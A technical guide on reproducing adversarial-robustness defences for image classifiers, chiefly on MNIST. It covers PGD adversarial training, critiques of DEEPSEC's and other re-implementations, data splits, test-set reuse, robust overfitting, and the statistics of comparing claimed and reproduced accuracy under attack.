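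They also invited other researchers to attack a network trained with this code, which gives re-implementers a well-tested figure to aim for. The strongest attack in the original paper reduced accuracy to 89.3%, and after almost four years of submissions the lowest white-box result for the challenge network was 88.00%. Comparing the two networks shows roughly how closely one training run should match another. Accuracy under FGSM is 95.6% for the paper's network and 96.36% for the challenge network. Under 100 steps of PGD, it is 91.8% and 92.52%.

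### When the network is too small

A robust classifier has to give the right label to an image and to every altered version of it within the perturbation limit. Even if a straight line separates two groups of points, a much more winding boundary may be needed to separate the squares of allowed perturbations around them. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected adversarial training to need more capacity (a larger network) than ordinary training.

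They tested this on MNIST, starting with a very small network that had 2 filters in the first convolutional layer, 4 in the second and 64 fully connected units. They then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. Four doublings give the network described above, which has over 200 times as many weights as the smallest one.

Small networks trained against PGD ended up assigning the same digit to every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. Such a network is right about 10% of the time, with or without an attack. Its loss stays near log 10, or 2.30, the loss from giving every digit a probability of one tenth, which makes the failure easy to recognise in a training log. The loss on adversarial examples fell as capacity grew.

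The attack used in training mattered as much as the network's size. Networks trained on FGSM examples at a budget of 0.3 adapted to those examples, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. High accuracy under FGSM can therefore be misleading. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the smaller of two networks trained with FGSM was 87.4% accurate on clean images, 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

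Mądry and colleagues also examined two of their robust MNIST networks, trained from different random initial weights. In each, only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer had any effect, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies each pixel by a constant α, subtracts a constant β and sets negative results to zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, every pixel below 0.1 gives zero, even after an attacker changes it by up to 0.3.

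A copy may need more than 3 filters, because training may require more filters than the finished network uses. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting network on every test image.

### DEEPSEC's version

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences under uniform conditions, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. They re-implemented many attacks and defences for it. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) identified three ways in which DEEPSEC's version of PGD training departed from the original: the loss included clean images, the network was too small, and training lasted 20 epochs (1.2 million training images), whereas Carlini puts the original at 83 epochs (about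 5 million).

DEEPSEC's developers admitted the first error and promised to correct it in their reply to Carlini's complaint on the project's code page, *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019). They argued that it should not weaken the defence, because a clean image also lies within the budget and only adds useless data. But adding clean images changes which weights minimise the training loss. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.02 on clean images and 0.40 on adversarial ones, while another has 0.10 and 0.35. The second set has the lower loss when training uses only adversarial examples. With an equal mix, the averages are 0.21 and 0.225, so the first set has the lower loss even though it is worse under attack. Aleksander Mądry wrote in the same discussion that his group had found networks trained on such mixtures to be less robust.

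The developers stood by their choice of a small network and short training. They gave every defence the same architecture, batch size, optimiser and number of epochs because they thought it unfair to compare defences on different networks or to tune each one separately. They accepted that it would be better to add experiments using a larger network for all the defences.

It is reasonable to ask which defence works best on a small network after 20 epochs, as someone with limited computing power may well want to know. Mądry agreed that fixing the architecture and the number of steps could be a valid way to compare defences if the researchers then tuned the remaining settings, such as those of PGD. He objected to drawing broad conclusions from a setup that could severely weaken one of the methods. Carlini went further, calling it disingenuous to ignore the original paper's finding about capacity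 and still call the method PGD adversarial training.

DEEPSEC ranked a simpler form of adversarial training above PGD training, contrary to earlier work. Carlini says only that the three departures may have caused this. The test could also have contributed. Ling and colleagues created adversarial examples on undefended networks, then tested the defended networks on them. They judged each defence by its average result over many attacks, although a real attacker would choose the most effective attack.

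Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much a test with transferred images can flatter a weak defence. They compared two large networks, one trained with FGSM and the other with PGD:

| Seven-step PGD attack | FGSM-trained network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Images made on an undefended network | 56.5% | 86.0% |
| Images made on the network itself | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Testing on the transferred images still ranks the two networks correctly, but a network with no robustness appears to withstand more than half of the attacks.

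DEEPSEC's developers also replied to this criticism, under Carlini's *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). They pointed out that their paper had specified an attacker who knows the original network but not the defence. They added that an adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill, and that nobody can prove a particular one is the best. Both points are correct, but the paper's general conclusions did not repeat the restriction on what the attacker knows. Carlini reported that a speaker at another security conference had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

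DEEPSEC's attack code was also weak. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, its FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same network. Its JSMA succeeded on 76%, compared with 95% for the official version in the CleverHans library. Its PGD reached 82.4%, although earlier work had reported 100%. If the training loop uses the same faulty code, adversarial training also becomes less effective, because the network is never trained on strong adversarial examples.

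Another problem was that DEEPSEC tested a defence only on adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended network. Against PGD training on CIFAR-10, a one-step attack called LLC had a success rate of 39%, and its iterated version, ILLC, only 16.3%. But LLC had fooled the undefended network on just 134 of 1,000 images, so its 39% was about 52 successes, compared with 163 for ILLC.

### Sabre's baseline

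The paper that introduced Sabre, a defence that processes images before classifying them, compared it on MNIST with an existing defence, adversarial training. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that the paper reported an attack success rate of over 70% against adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.3, while the established figure is about 11%.

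Carlini does not say which setting was responsible. An unusually strong attack is an unlikely explanation, because no submission to the MNIST challenge had raised the error rate above 12%. The fault is much more likely to be in the baseline's training or the scale of the budget.

A mistake that weakens the re-implemented baseline makes the new defence look better. If the new defence has 90% accuracy under attack and the baseline's established accuracy is 89%, the gain is one percentage point, but a faulty copy with 30% accuracy makes it appear to be 60. Researchers also have little reason to question a weak baseline, since it supports their own claim.

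### Settings that papers rarely discuss

Anyone can find the mistakes in DEEPSEC's training code by comparing it with the original paper. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for less obvious causes of disagreement. They listed the settings of 21 versions of adversarial training for CIFAR-10, which ran for 30 to 300 epochs with batch sizes from 32 to 256. They then changed one setting at a time, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

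Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, had the largest effect. The earlier papers had used values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. On one large network, these values gave accuracies of 49.45%, 52.08% and 56.60% under a ten-step PGD attack. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.87% and 86.14%, so a re-implementer who checked only clean images would have seen little difference.

Pang and colleagues tested other settings on a smaller network. In this selection of their results, AutoAttack is a standard collection of four attacks:

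| Change to the training | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Adam as the optimiser, instead of gradient descent with momentum | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
| Training attack stops early on many images | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Learning rate rises gradually over the first 10 epochs | 82.45% | 53.43% | 48.26% |
| Batch normalisation uses stored averages during the training attack | 83.48% | 53.64% | 48.75% |

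Switching to Adam improved clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by more than four percentage points. Stopping the training attack early raised clean accuracy by four points. Accuracy barely fell under PGD, but it fell by about two and a half points under AutoAttack. Gradually raising the learning rate made almost no difference.

The last row concerns batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. These come either from the current batch ("train mode") or from averages stored during training ("eval mode"). Across six architectures, using eval mode during the training attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points and changed accuracy under PGD by less than 0.6 points.

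Some settings also depend on each other. When Pang and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 to 512 images without changing the learning rate, accuracy under PGD fell from 53.58% to 50.69%. Accuracy recovered to 53.36% when they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

Training settings can determine which method appears better. Pang and colleagues re-implemented TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and changed only its weight decay, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.85% to 54.64%, a gain at least as large as the improvements many papers claim.

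Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. For MNIST, the findings are better used as a list of things to check, and should not be used to correct a result by a specific number of points.

### What has to match

The table combines this evidence with the MNIST settings from the original paper:

| Setting | Original on MNIST | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|---|
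| Capacity | 32 and 64 filters, 1,024 units | A network that is much too small gives every image the same digit |
| Loss | Adversarial examples only | Adding clean images lowers robustness |
| Attack used in training | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | FGSM at 0.3 gives no robustness to PGD; steps that are too few or too small leave part of the budget unexplored |
| Budget in training | 0.3 | Accuracy falls sharply soon after the test budget exceeds the training budget |
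| Starting point of PGD | Random, new in each epoch | A fixed start makes the training examples less varied |
| Epochs and learning-rate schedule | 83 epochs, according to Carlini | Too few leave the network undertrained; too many can lead to overfitting |
| Optimiser and weight decay | Not in the paper | A loss of several points under attack on CIFAR-10, with little change in clean accuracy |
| Initial weights | Random | Less than one point between the paper's network and the challenge network |
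| Dropout and batch normalisation | Neither in the description | Dropout left on during an attack makes its gradients noisy; the mode of batch normalisation mainly affects clean accuracy |
| Pixel range and scale of ε | 0 to 1, with ε = 0.3 | The attacker gets a different budget from the one stated |

A wrong pixel scale is easy to miss because the program still runs. Many MNIST programs subtract the mean from every pixel and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. An attack budget of 0.3 in these units is only 0.09 on the original scale. If the pixels run from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.3 is half the intended one, and if they run from 0 to 255, it is less than a third of one grey level. In each case accuracy under attack looks excellent. If the same mistake affects both training and testing, the copy appears to confirm the original, although it would fail at the intended budget.

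The limits on pixel values also need checking. In a draft of his DEEPSEC critique, Carlini notes that the DEEPSEC paper gives limits of −0.5 and 0.5 for one attack, whereas the code correctly uses 0 and 1. Applying the printed limits to images scaled from 0 to 1 would halve the value of every fully inked pixel. A short program can catch such errors by checking every attacked image against its original, as a script in the MNIST challenge does before calculating accuracy.

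### How to show that a deviation is harmless

Some changes are harmless for mathematical reasons. For instance, a re-implementer can use pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 if the budget, the step size and the pixel limits are all multiplied by 255 and the network divides its input by 255 before the first layer. The first layer then receives the same numbers in both versions.

If the original weights are available, a re-implementer can check new code without training anything. Carlini's draft describes such a test. He loaded the weights of DEEPSEC's undefended MNIST network into a second program, written with a different software library, and confirmed that the two agreed on every training and test image, in confidence as well as in the predicted digit. He then ran CleverHans's FGSM in the second program and showed the resulting images to DEEPSEC's original network. The error rate was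 61% in both, so the low figure in the DEEPSEC paper had to come from its attack code. (The finished critique gives 66%.)

The same test works for a defence. If the original robust network gives identical outputs in the new code and about the published accuracy under the new attack, the architecture, pixel scale and attack are probably right. Any remaining difference between the copy and the original must come from training. For adversarial training on MNIST, anyone can run this test with the released challenge networks. Carlini criticises DEEPSEC's developers for not comparing their attacks with CleverHans in a similar way.

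Changes to the training need a controlled comparison. The re-implementer trains one network with the original setting and another with the new one, keeps everything else the same, and attacks both as strongly as possible. Several runs of each are better than one, because the random starting weights also affect the result. Matching clean accuracy does not establish that the two networks are equally robust, as the experiments with weight decay show, and neither does matching accuracy under a weak attack.

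When the original setting is unknown or takes too much compute to run, the re-implementer can try several plausible values, tuning them on images outside the test set. If the copy reaches the established accuracy under strong attacks with all of them, the setting probably doesn't matter. If only some values work, the setting is part of the defence, and a failure with one of the others is weak evidence against the published method.

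## Which images may be used to train, tune and test?

A copy of a defence has to be tuned on images that were not used to train it. MNIST has training and test images but no third set for tuning, so the test images can easily end up being used for it. Once they have been, they no longer give an unbiased measurement of the result.

### Three jobs for the data

The researcher uses training images to fit the network's weights, and validation images to choose between networks, such as ones trained at different temperatures, or between checkpoints (versions of one network saved after different epochs). The researcher then evaluates the chosen network on the test images. Test images can influence the result even if the network never trains on them, because any decision based on test accuracy favours networks that happen to suit those images.

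For defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues mention only the official training and test sets, and compared temperatures on test images. The 0.45% attack success rate they quote is the lowest in that comparison, though every temperature from 20 upwards did almost as well. Comparing temperatures on a validation set instead wouldn't have revealed the defence's weakness, because the unmodified attack would have failed on those images too.

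### How picking the best inflates the figure

Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy under attack of 90%, and that each fails on images independently of the others, like 20 people tossing identical biased coins. On 1,000 images, one checkpoint might fail 108 times and another 83 times by pure chance. A researcher who reports only the best checkpoint will, on average, report these figures:

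| Images attacked | Average checkpoint | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90.6% |

Real checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. If every checkpoint fails on the same 8% of images and each fails independently on a further 2%, the best score among 20 checkpoints averages about 90.8% on 1,000 images.

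Choosing on validation images removes the bias. The winner scored higher on those images by chance, but its accuracy on the test images averages 90%, like the others'.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test images as common practice and measures the damage as a model's accuracy when tuned on the test images minus its accuracy when tuned on validation images. The same comparison would work with accuracy under attack. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, points out that reporting the best configuration causes bias whatever search method found it.

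### Splitting the 60,000

Carlini's (2016) *setup_mnist.py*, part of the code for his and Wagner's attacks, holds out the first 5,000 training images for validation, leaves the other 55,000 for training and keeps the 10,000 test images separate. This split is sound, but it is less representative than it looks because of the order of the images in the file.

In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou traced the MNIST digits back to their writers and found that every second image among the first 58,100 is by a high-school student. The other training images are all by US Census Bureau employees, in long runs by the same person. Carlini's validation set therefore contains both groups in equal numbers, but the students in it also wrote thousands of the remaining training images. Since no writer appears in both the official training and test sets, accuracy may be slightly higher on these validation images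 than on the test images. This matters little for choosing between settings, because all of them benefit. Holding out the last 1,000 images would be worse, because they are all by Census employees, probably about ten of them.

A random draw avoids the second problem, and a split by writer, using the identities that Yadav and Bottou recovered, avoids both. A clean procedure could look like this:

1. Draw 5,000 of the 60,000 training images at random, record their positions in the file, and train on the other 55,000.
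2. List the settings to try, such as temperatures, numbers of epochs or detection thresholds.
3. Attack the validation images under each setting, with the same threat model as in the final test, and pick the setting with the highest accuracy under attack.
4. Freeze the whole defence.
5. Attack the test images and report the result, whatever it is.

If the original network was trained on all 60,000 images, the re-implementer can retrain on the full set with the chosen settings after step 3. The attack in step 3 has to be strong, or the procedure will select whichever setting masks gradients best.

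Step 5 restricts how the researcher may change the defence, but the attack may still be changed. If a first attack leaves accuracy at 93% and a longer one lowers it to 89%, the researcher should report 89%, the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. But a researcher who changes the defence after seeing the result and then retests it on the same images is tuning on the test set.

### When longer training makes a defence worse

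The choice of epoch can matter a great deal in adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks for much longer than necessary and tracked their accuracy under PGD on the test images. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under attack peaked shortly after the first cut and then declined, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting.

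The table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under attack on the test images, and the final figures are averages over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | Budget | Under attack, best | Under attack, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
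| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while accuracy under attack fell by 6.6 to 8.2 percentage points. Someone who monitored only clean images would have seen no reason to stop training. With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the drop on these datasets was smaller, at 1.2 to 5.7 points. The ImageNet figures are less certain because they come from further training of released networks whose accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

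Robust overfitting also distorted a comparison between methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a published accuracy of 56.6% under PGD on CIFAR-10, which seemed a clear advance on ordinary PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping early, at the checkpoint that did best on the test images. When they ran the TRADES code to the end of a longer schedule, accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack when they chose its checkpoint the same way. The TRADES paper also describes 100 epochs of training, but the released code stops after 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. A re-implementer who followed the paper and kept the final network could have obtained a noticeably weaker defence without making any mistake.

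Both of those comparisons used test images to choose the checkpoint. To measure the effect of a proper split, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a smaller network. The checkpoint chosen on the held-out images had 53.1% accuracy under attack on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen on the test set. Choosing on held-out images therefore kept almost all the benefit of early stopping, and choosing on test images inflated the result by only 0.2 points.

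Rice and colleagues still tuned the learning-rate schedule on the test images. The best of 13 settings beat the default by only 0.7 points, so some of the gain may be luck.

They also tried several other remedies, including weight decay and altered or additional training images, but none beat early stopping on its own. Researchers disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to excessive memorisation of labels that assign all the probability to one class. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) looks at training images with a small loss, which make up most of the data when the training attack is too weak to cause overfitting.

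### The gap between training and test images

Rice and colleagues did not test MNIST, but earlier results suggest that the problem is much smaller there. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared accuracy under attack on training and test images. On MNIST, test accuracy was around 90% and stayed close to training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the gap appeared only under attack.

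Schmidt and colleagues explain the contrast with two simplified models of image data. In one, the pixel values of each class scatter around an average in a bell curve, and the averages of the two classes are exact opposites. They choose the amount of scatter so that a single training example is enough for an accurate classifier. Under an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε, the number of examples $n$ needed with $d$ pixels satisfies

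$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The lower bound holds for every training method, so a better algorithm cannot make up for missing data.

In the other model, each pixel is either −1 or 1. Rounding every pixel to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is enough again. MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. To test the explanation, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed threshold filters, like those Mądry and colleagues had found in their trained networks. This network needed far fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, threshold filters made no significant difference.

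A network's ability to fit its training images under attack is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports an extreme case on CIFAR-10, with networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs. After 3,000 epochs, one of them had verified accuracy of almost 100% on the training images for perturbations of size 1, but did much worse on the test images.

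A reproduction must also use the same amount of data as the original. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding unlabelled images. These images help because one can check whether an attack changes a network's prediction without knowing the right answer. A reproduction trained without them may fall short for that reason alone. Schmidt and colleagues' curves of accuracy against training-set size are also unsuitable as targets, since each point is the best result over several training budgets and network sizes.

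### Which test images to attack

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often use only part of the test set. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images. On MNIST, the choice of images matters because the two halves of the test set differ in difficulty. *Cold Case* traced the images to their sources and found that the first half is harder, although *The MNIST Database* describes the first 5,000 images as easier. High-school students wrote the first 5,001 digits, while only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999, which are very clean.

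Carlini and Wagner measured distances to adversarial examples on the first 1,000 test images, so all of their images come from the harder half. Their comparison of distilled and undefended networks is still fair, because they used the same images for both. But a re-implementer who attacks 1,000 randomly chosen images will probably get somewhat different averages. Carlini's script *test_attack.py* (2016) also takes test images in file order, so anyone who adapts it gets students' digits unless they start thousands of images later.

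Counting images that the network already misclassifies affects both accuracy under attack and success rates. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether to count them, and Carlini's script does not filter them out. The choice hardly matters when clean accuracy is 99%, but some defences lower clean accuracy considerably. If a defence classifies 90% of clean images correctly and 81% under attack, its score over all images is 81%. Its score over only the images it originally got right is 90%, which hides the loss of clean accuracy.

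A filter based on another network can distort the result further, as Carlini showed for DEEPSEC. A similar problem arises if a re-implementer attacks only the images that the copy classifies correctly, while the original paper attacked those its own network classified correctly. The two sets can differ, especially among badly written digits, which are also the easiest to attack. Publishing the positions of the attacked images in the test file and reporting accuracy over all those images avoids this problem.

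Some defences include a detector that scores how suspicious each image is and rejects those above a threshold. The defender might set the threshold so that it wrongly rejects 1% of clean images. With 5,000 clean validation images, that means placing it just below the 50 highest scores. If the defender uses the detector's training images instead, the threshold may be too strict, because those images tend to score lower than new ones. Choosing the threshold on the test images, after seeing the adversarial examples' scores, tunes the detector to the attack it is supposed to withstand.

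Carlini and colleagues point out that black-box threat models differ in whether the attacker has the defender's training data. A reproduction that gives the attacker more or less data than the original did tests a different claim, because a substitute network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images will usually imitate the defended network better than one trained on a few hundred. The images used to train the substitute should also be separate from the test images under attack, unless the threat model allows the attacker to prepare with them.

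### Twenty-five years of the same 10,000 images

Even a researcher who follows all these rules inherits choices that others made on the MNIST test set. Architectures and training settings became popular partly because they did well on those 10,000 images. Yadav and Bottou could measure the effect with the 50,000 lost test digits from their reconstruction, which they call QMNIST. These are some of their error rates on clean images for models trained on the original MNIST training set:

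| Model | Usual 10,000 | Fresh 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Fully connected network, 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |

Every model did slightly worse on the fresh images, but only the last two in the ranking swapped places, and the difference between them is tiny. Yadav and Bottou conclude that overuse has had a real effect, though a much smaller one than many had feared. Part of the increase in error may instead be because the usual 10,000 images are slightly easier. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a digit the most common label among the three most similar training images, has very little to tune, yet its error rose by about as much as LeNet-5's.

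CIFAR-10 shows larger drops with a similar pattern. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10%. Newer models lost less than older ones, even though they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences between the two sets of images rather than to overuse of the old one. They extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), and the order of the models again stayed almost the same.

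All these comparisons concern clean accuracy, and a defence tuned against one attack on the usual test images could behave differently. QMNIST makes this easy to check. Its reconstructed images are accurate enough for the purpose. Among the 60,000 training digits, 147 are shifted by one pixel, and otherwise no pixel differs from the original by more than 3 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the usual attack budget of 0.3. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) similarly used a new CIFAR-10 test set to guard against the effects of test-set reuse.

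The researcher would draw at least 1,000 of the fresh digits at random and attack both the original network and the copy with the same settings as on the usual test set. If both lose about the same accuracy, the usual images are probably easier. If only the original network does clearly worse, its developers may have tuned it to the usual test images, in which case the published figure was too high. If only the copy does clearly worse, the researcher should check whether test images leaked into their own tuning.

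## How large a gap between claimed and reproduced robustness matters?

Suppose a paper reports 89% accuracy under attack and a copy of the defence reaches 87%. The gap may come from the choice of test images, randomness in training or the attack, a stronger attack, or a different definition of success. The copy may also be less robust than the original. Some of these causes shift the result by a few hundredths of a percentage point and others by almost 40 points, so a re-implementer has to work out how much each could contribute.

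### The sample of test images

Researchers who attack 1,000 digits usually want to know how the network would do on digits in general. If they draw $n$ images at random and a share $p$ survives the attack, the typical distance between $p$ and the true share is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of $p$ contains the true share in about 95% of such draws. For 89% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) = 0.0099, or 0.99 points, and the interval extends 1.9 points each way. The last column below applies when two figures near 89% come from separate samples, which makes the uncertainty √2 times as large:

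| Images attacked | 95% half-width, one figure | 95% half-width, gap between two figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 8.7 points |

With 100 images per network, an eight-point gap could be chance. But if two teams attack the same released network on all 10,000 MNIST test images, sampling cannot explain any gap between their figures.

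The formula assumes a random draw. *Cold Case* showed that file order matters on MNIST. The mix of digits matters too. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the largest difference between two MNIST digits was 0.98 points in clean accuracy after ordinary training, and 6.00 points in accuracy under attack after adversarial training. A hand-picked sample with too many easy digits could therefore overstate accuracy under attack by several points, and the standard error would not reflect this.

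### Four successes in 900 attempts

The lowest attack success rate in the original distillation experiment was 0.45%, or about 4 successes in 900 attempts. The formula above is unreliable for so few successes, and with none it would give a standard error of zero. An exact calculation for 900 independent trials gives a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.1%.

But the 900 attempts were not independent, because there were nine on each of 100 images. If a sloppy 4 is easy to turn into a 9, it may also be easy to turn into a 7. Nine attempts on one image therefore provide less information than one attempt on each of nine images.

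How much less depends on how the four successes were spread across the images. If they fell on four different images, 4% of the images were vulnerable, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 9.9%. Each vulnerable image allowed one success in nine attempts, so dividing by nine gives a success rate between 0.1% and 1.1%, as before. If all four fell on one image, only 1% of the images were vulnerable, with an interval from 0.03% to 5.4%. If every vulnerable image allows four successes in nine attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 2.4%.

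With $m$ attempts per image and a correlation $\rho$ between attempts on the same image, the squared standard error is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all attempts were independent. For nine attempts and a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 5, so 900 attempts give the same precision as 180 independent ones.

A simple remedy is to calculate a success rate for each image and treat these 100 rates as the data. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √100, which is 0.22 points if the successes fell on four images and 0.44 points if they fell on one. Even 0.44 points is tiny compared with the drop from 95.89%.

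### Comparing two networks on the same images

When a re-implementer attacks the original network and the copy on the same images, most images give the same result for both. Only the others contribute to the gap. These are invented numbers for 1,000 images under attack:

| | Copy correct | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original correct** | 860 | 30 |
| **Original wrong** | 10 | 100 |

The original is correct on 890 images and the copy on 870, which is a gap of two points. If $b$ is the number of images that only the original gets right and $c$ the number that only the copy gets right, the gap and its standard error are

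$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b$ = 30 and $c$ = 10, the standard error is 0.63 points and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the same accuracies had come from two separate samples, the standard error would be 1.45 points and the interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8 points, which includes zero.

The result can also be checked without the formula. If the two networks were equally robust, each of the 40 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of 30 to 10 or worse, in either direction, would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

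Pairing results by image helps because some images are hard for almost any network. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes an experiment with MNIST networks trained from five random seeds. A measure of the distance to adversarial examples varied less between seeds for the same image than between images for the same seed.

A paired comparison requires the original model or a list of the images on which the original attack succeeded. It compares only two networks, so testing whether the two training procedures differ requires several networks trained with each.

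### Random numbers in the attack

PGD usually starts from a random point, and some black-box attacks choose every change at random. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, measured how much this matters for the AutoAttack collection. They ran it with four random seeds on each of four fixed networks:

| Dataset | Norm | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
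|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 points |

The largest standard deviation amounts to about two images in 10,000. The table includes no MNIST network, but AutoAttack's random seed is very unlikely to explain a gap of a whole point. Software versions can matter more than the seed. Croce and colleagues found that different versions changed the clean accuracy of a single ImageNet network by up to 0.16 points, probably because the programs resize images slightly differently.

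DEEPSEC's code for FGSM was far less stable. Carlini ran it 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, but did not say what changed between runs. In a footnote to an unfinished draft, Carlini mentions repeating the attack to obtain an interval, which suggests that the network stayed the same. FGSM has no random step, so the same images and weights should give the same result every time. If each run used a new sample of 1,000 images, the standard deviation would be only 1.5 points. Samples of about 48 images would be needed to produce 6.8. Another possible cause is dropout left on during the attack.

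The draft reports a success rate of 38.3% from DEEPSEC's own script, compared with 30.4% in the DEEPSEC paper. That 7.9-point difference is only 1.2 times the standard deviation Carlini later published, so the two results are compatible, although the draft calls the difference statistically significant. The 66% from his own version of FGSM is almost five standard deviations above the mean, too far to be plausibly explained by chance.

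Averaging repeated runs helps measure how stable an attack is, but an estimate of robust accuracy should count an image as fooled if any run fools the network on it. Suppose two runs each fool a network on 100 of 1,000 images, 90 of them the same. Together they fool it on 110 images, so its accuracy under attack is 89%, not the 90% that averaging gives. A reproduction with more random starts than the original will therefore tend to give a lower figure, even for an identical network.

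### Random numbers in training

Retraining a defence changes the initial weights and usually the order of the training images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives results for four versions of adversarial training, each run three times with different seeds. Under attacks that may change up to 20 pixels, the versions' average accuracies ranged from 61.2% to 65.5%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points.

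Two studies of MNIST networks reached very different results on certified robustness, which rests on proofs instead of attacks. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), networks trained from different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.057% in clean accuracy but 28.9% in certified robustness. Their certified robustness was closely correlated across two test sets (at least 0.966), so the networks themselves must have differed. The study covers only a few seeds and one architecture, and some of the spread may also reflect how easy each network is to verify.

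*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) tested networks that classify many noisy copies of an image and take a vote. It measured how large a change to the image the prediction is guaranteed to withstand, on average. For six training methods at three noise levels, the standard deviation of this average across five seeds was always below half a percent of its value.

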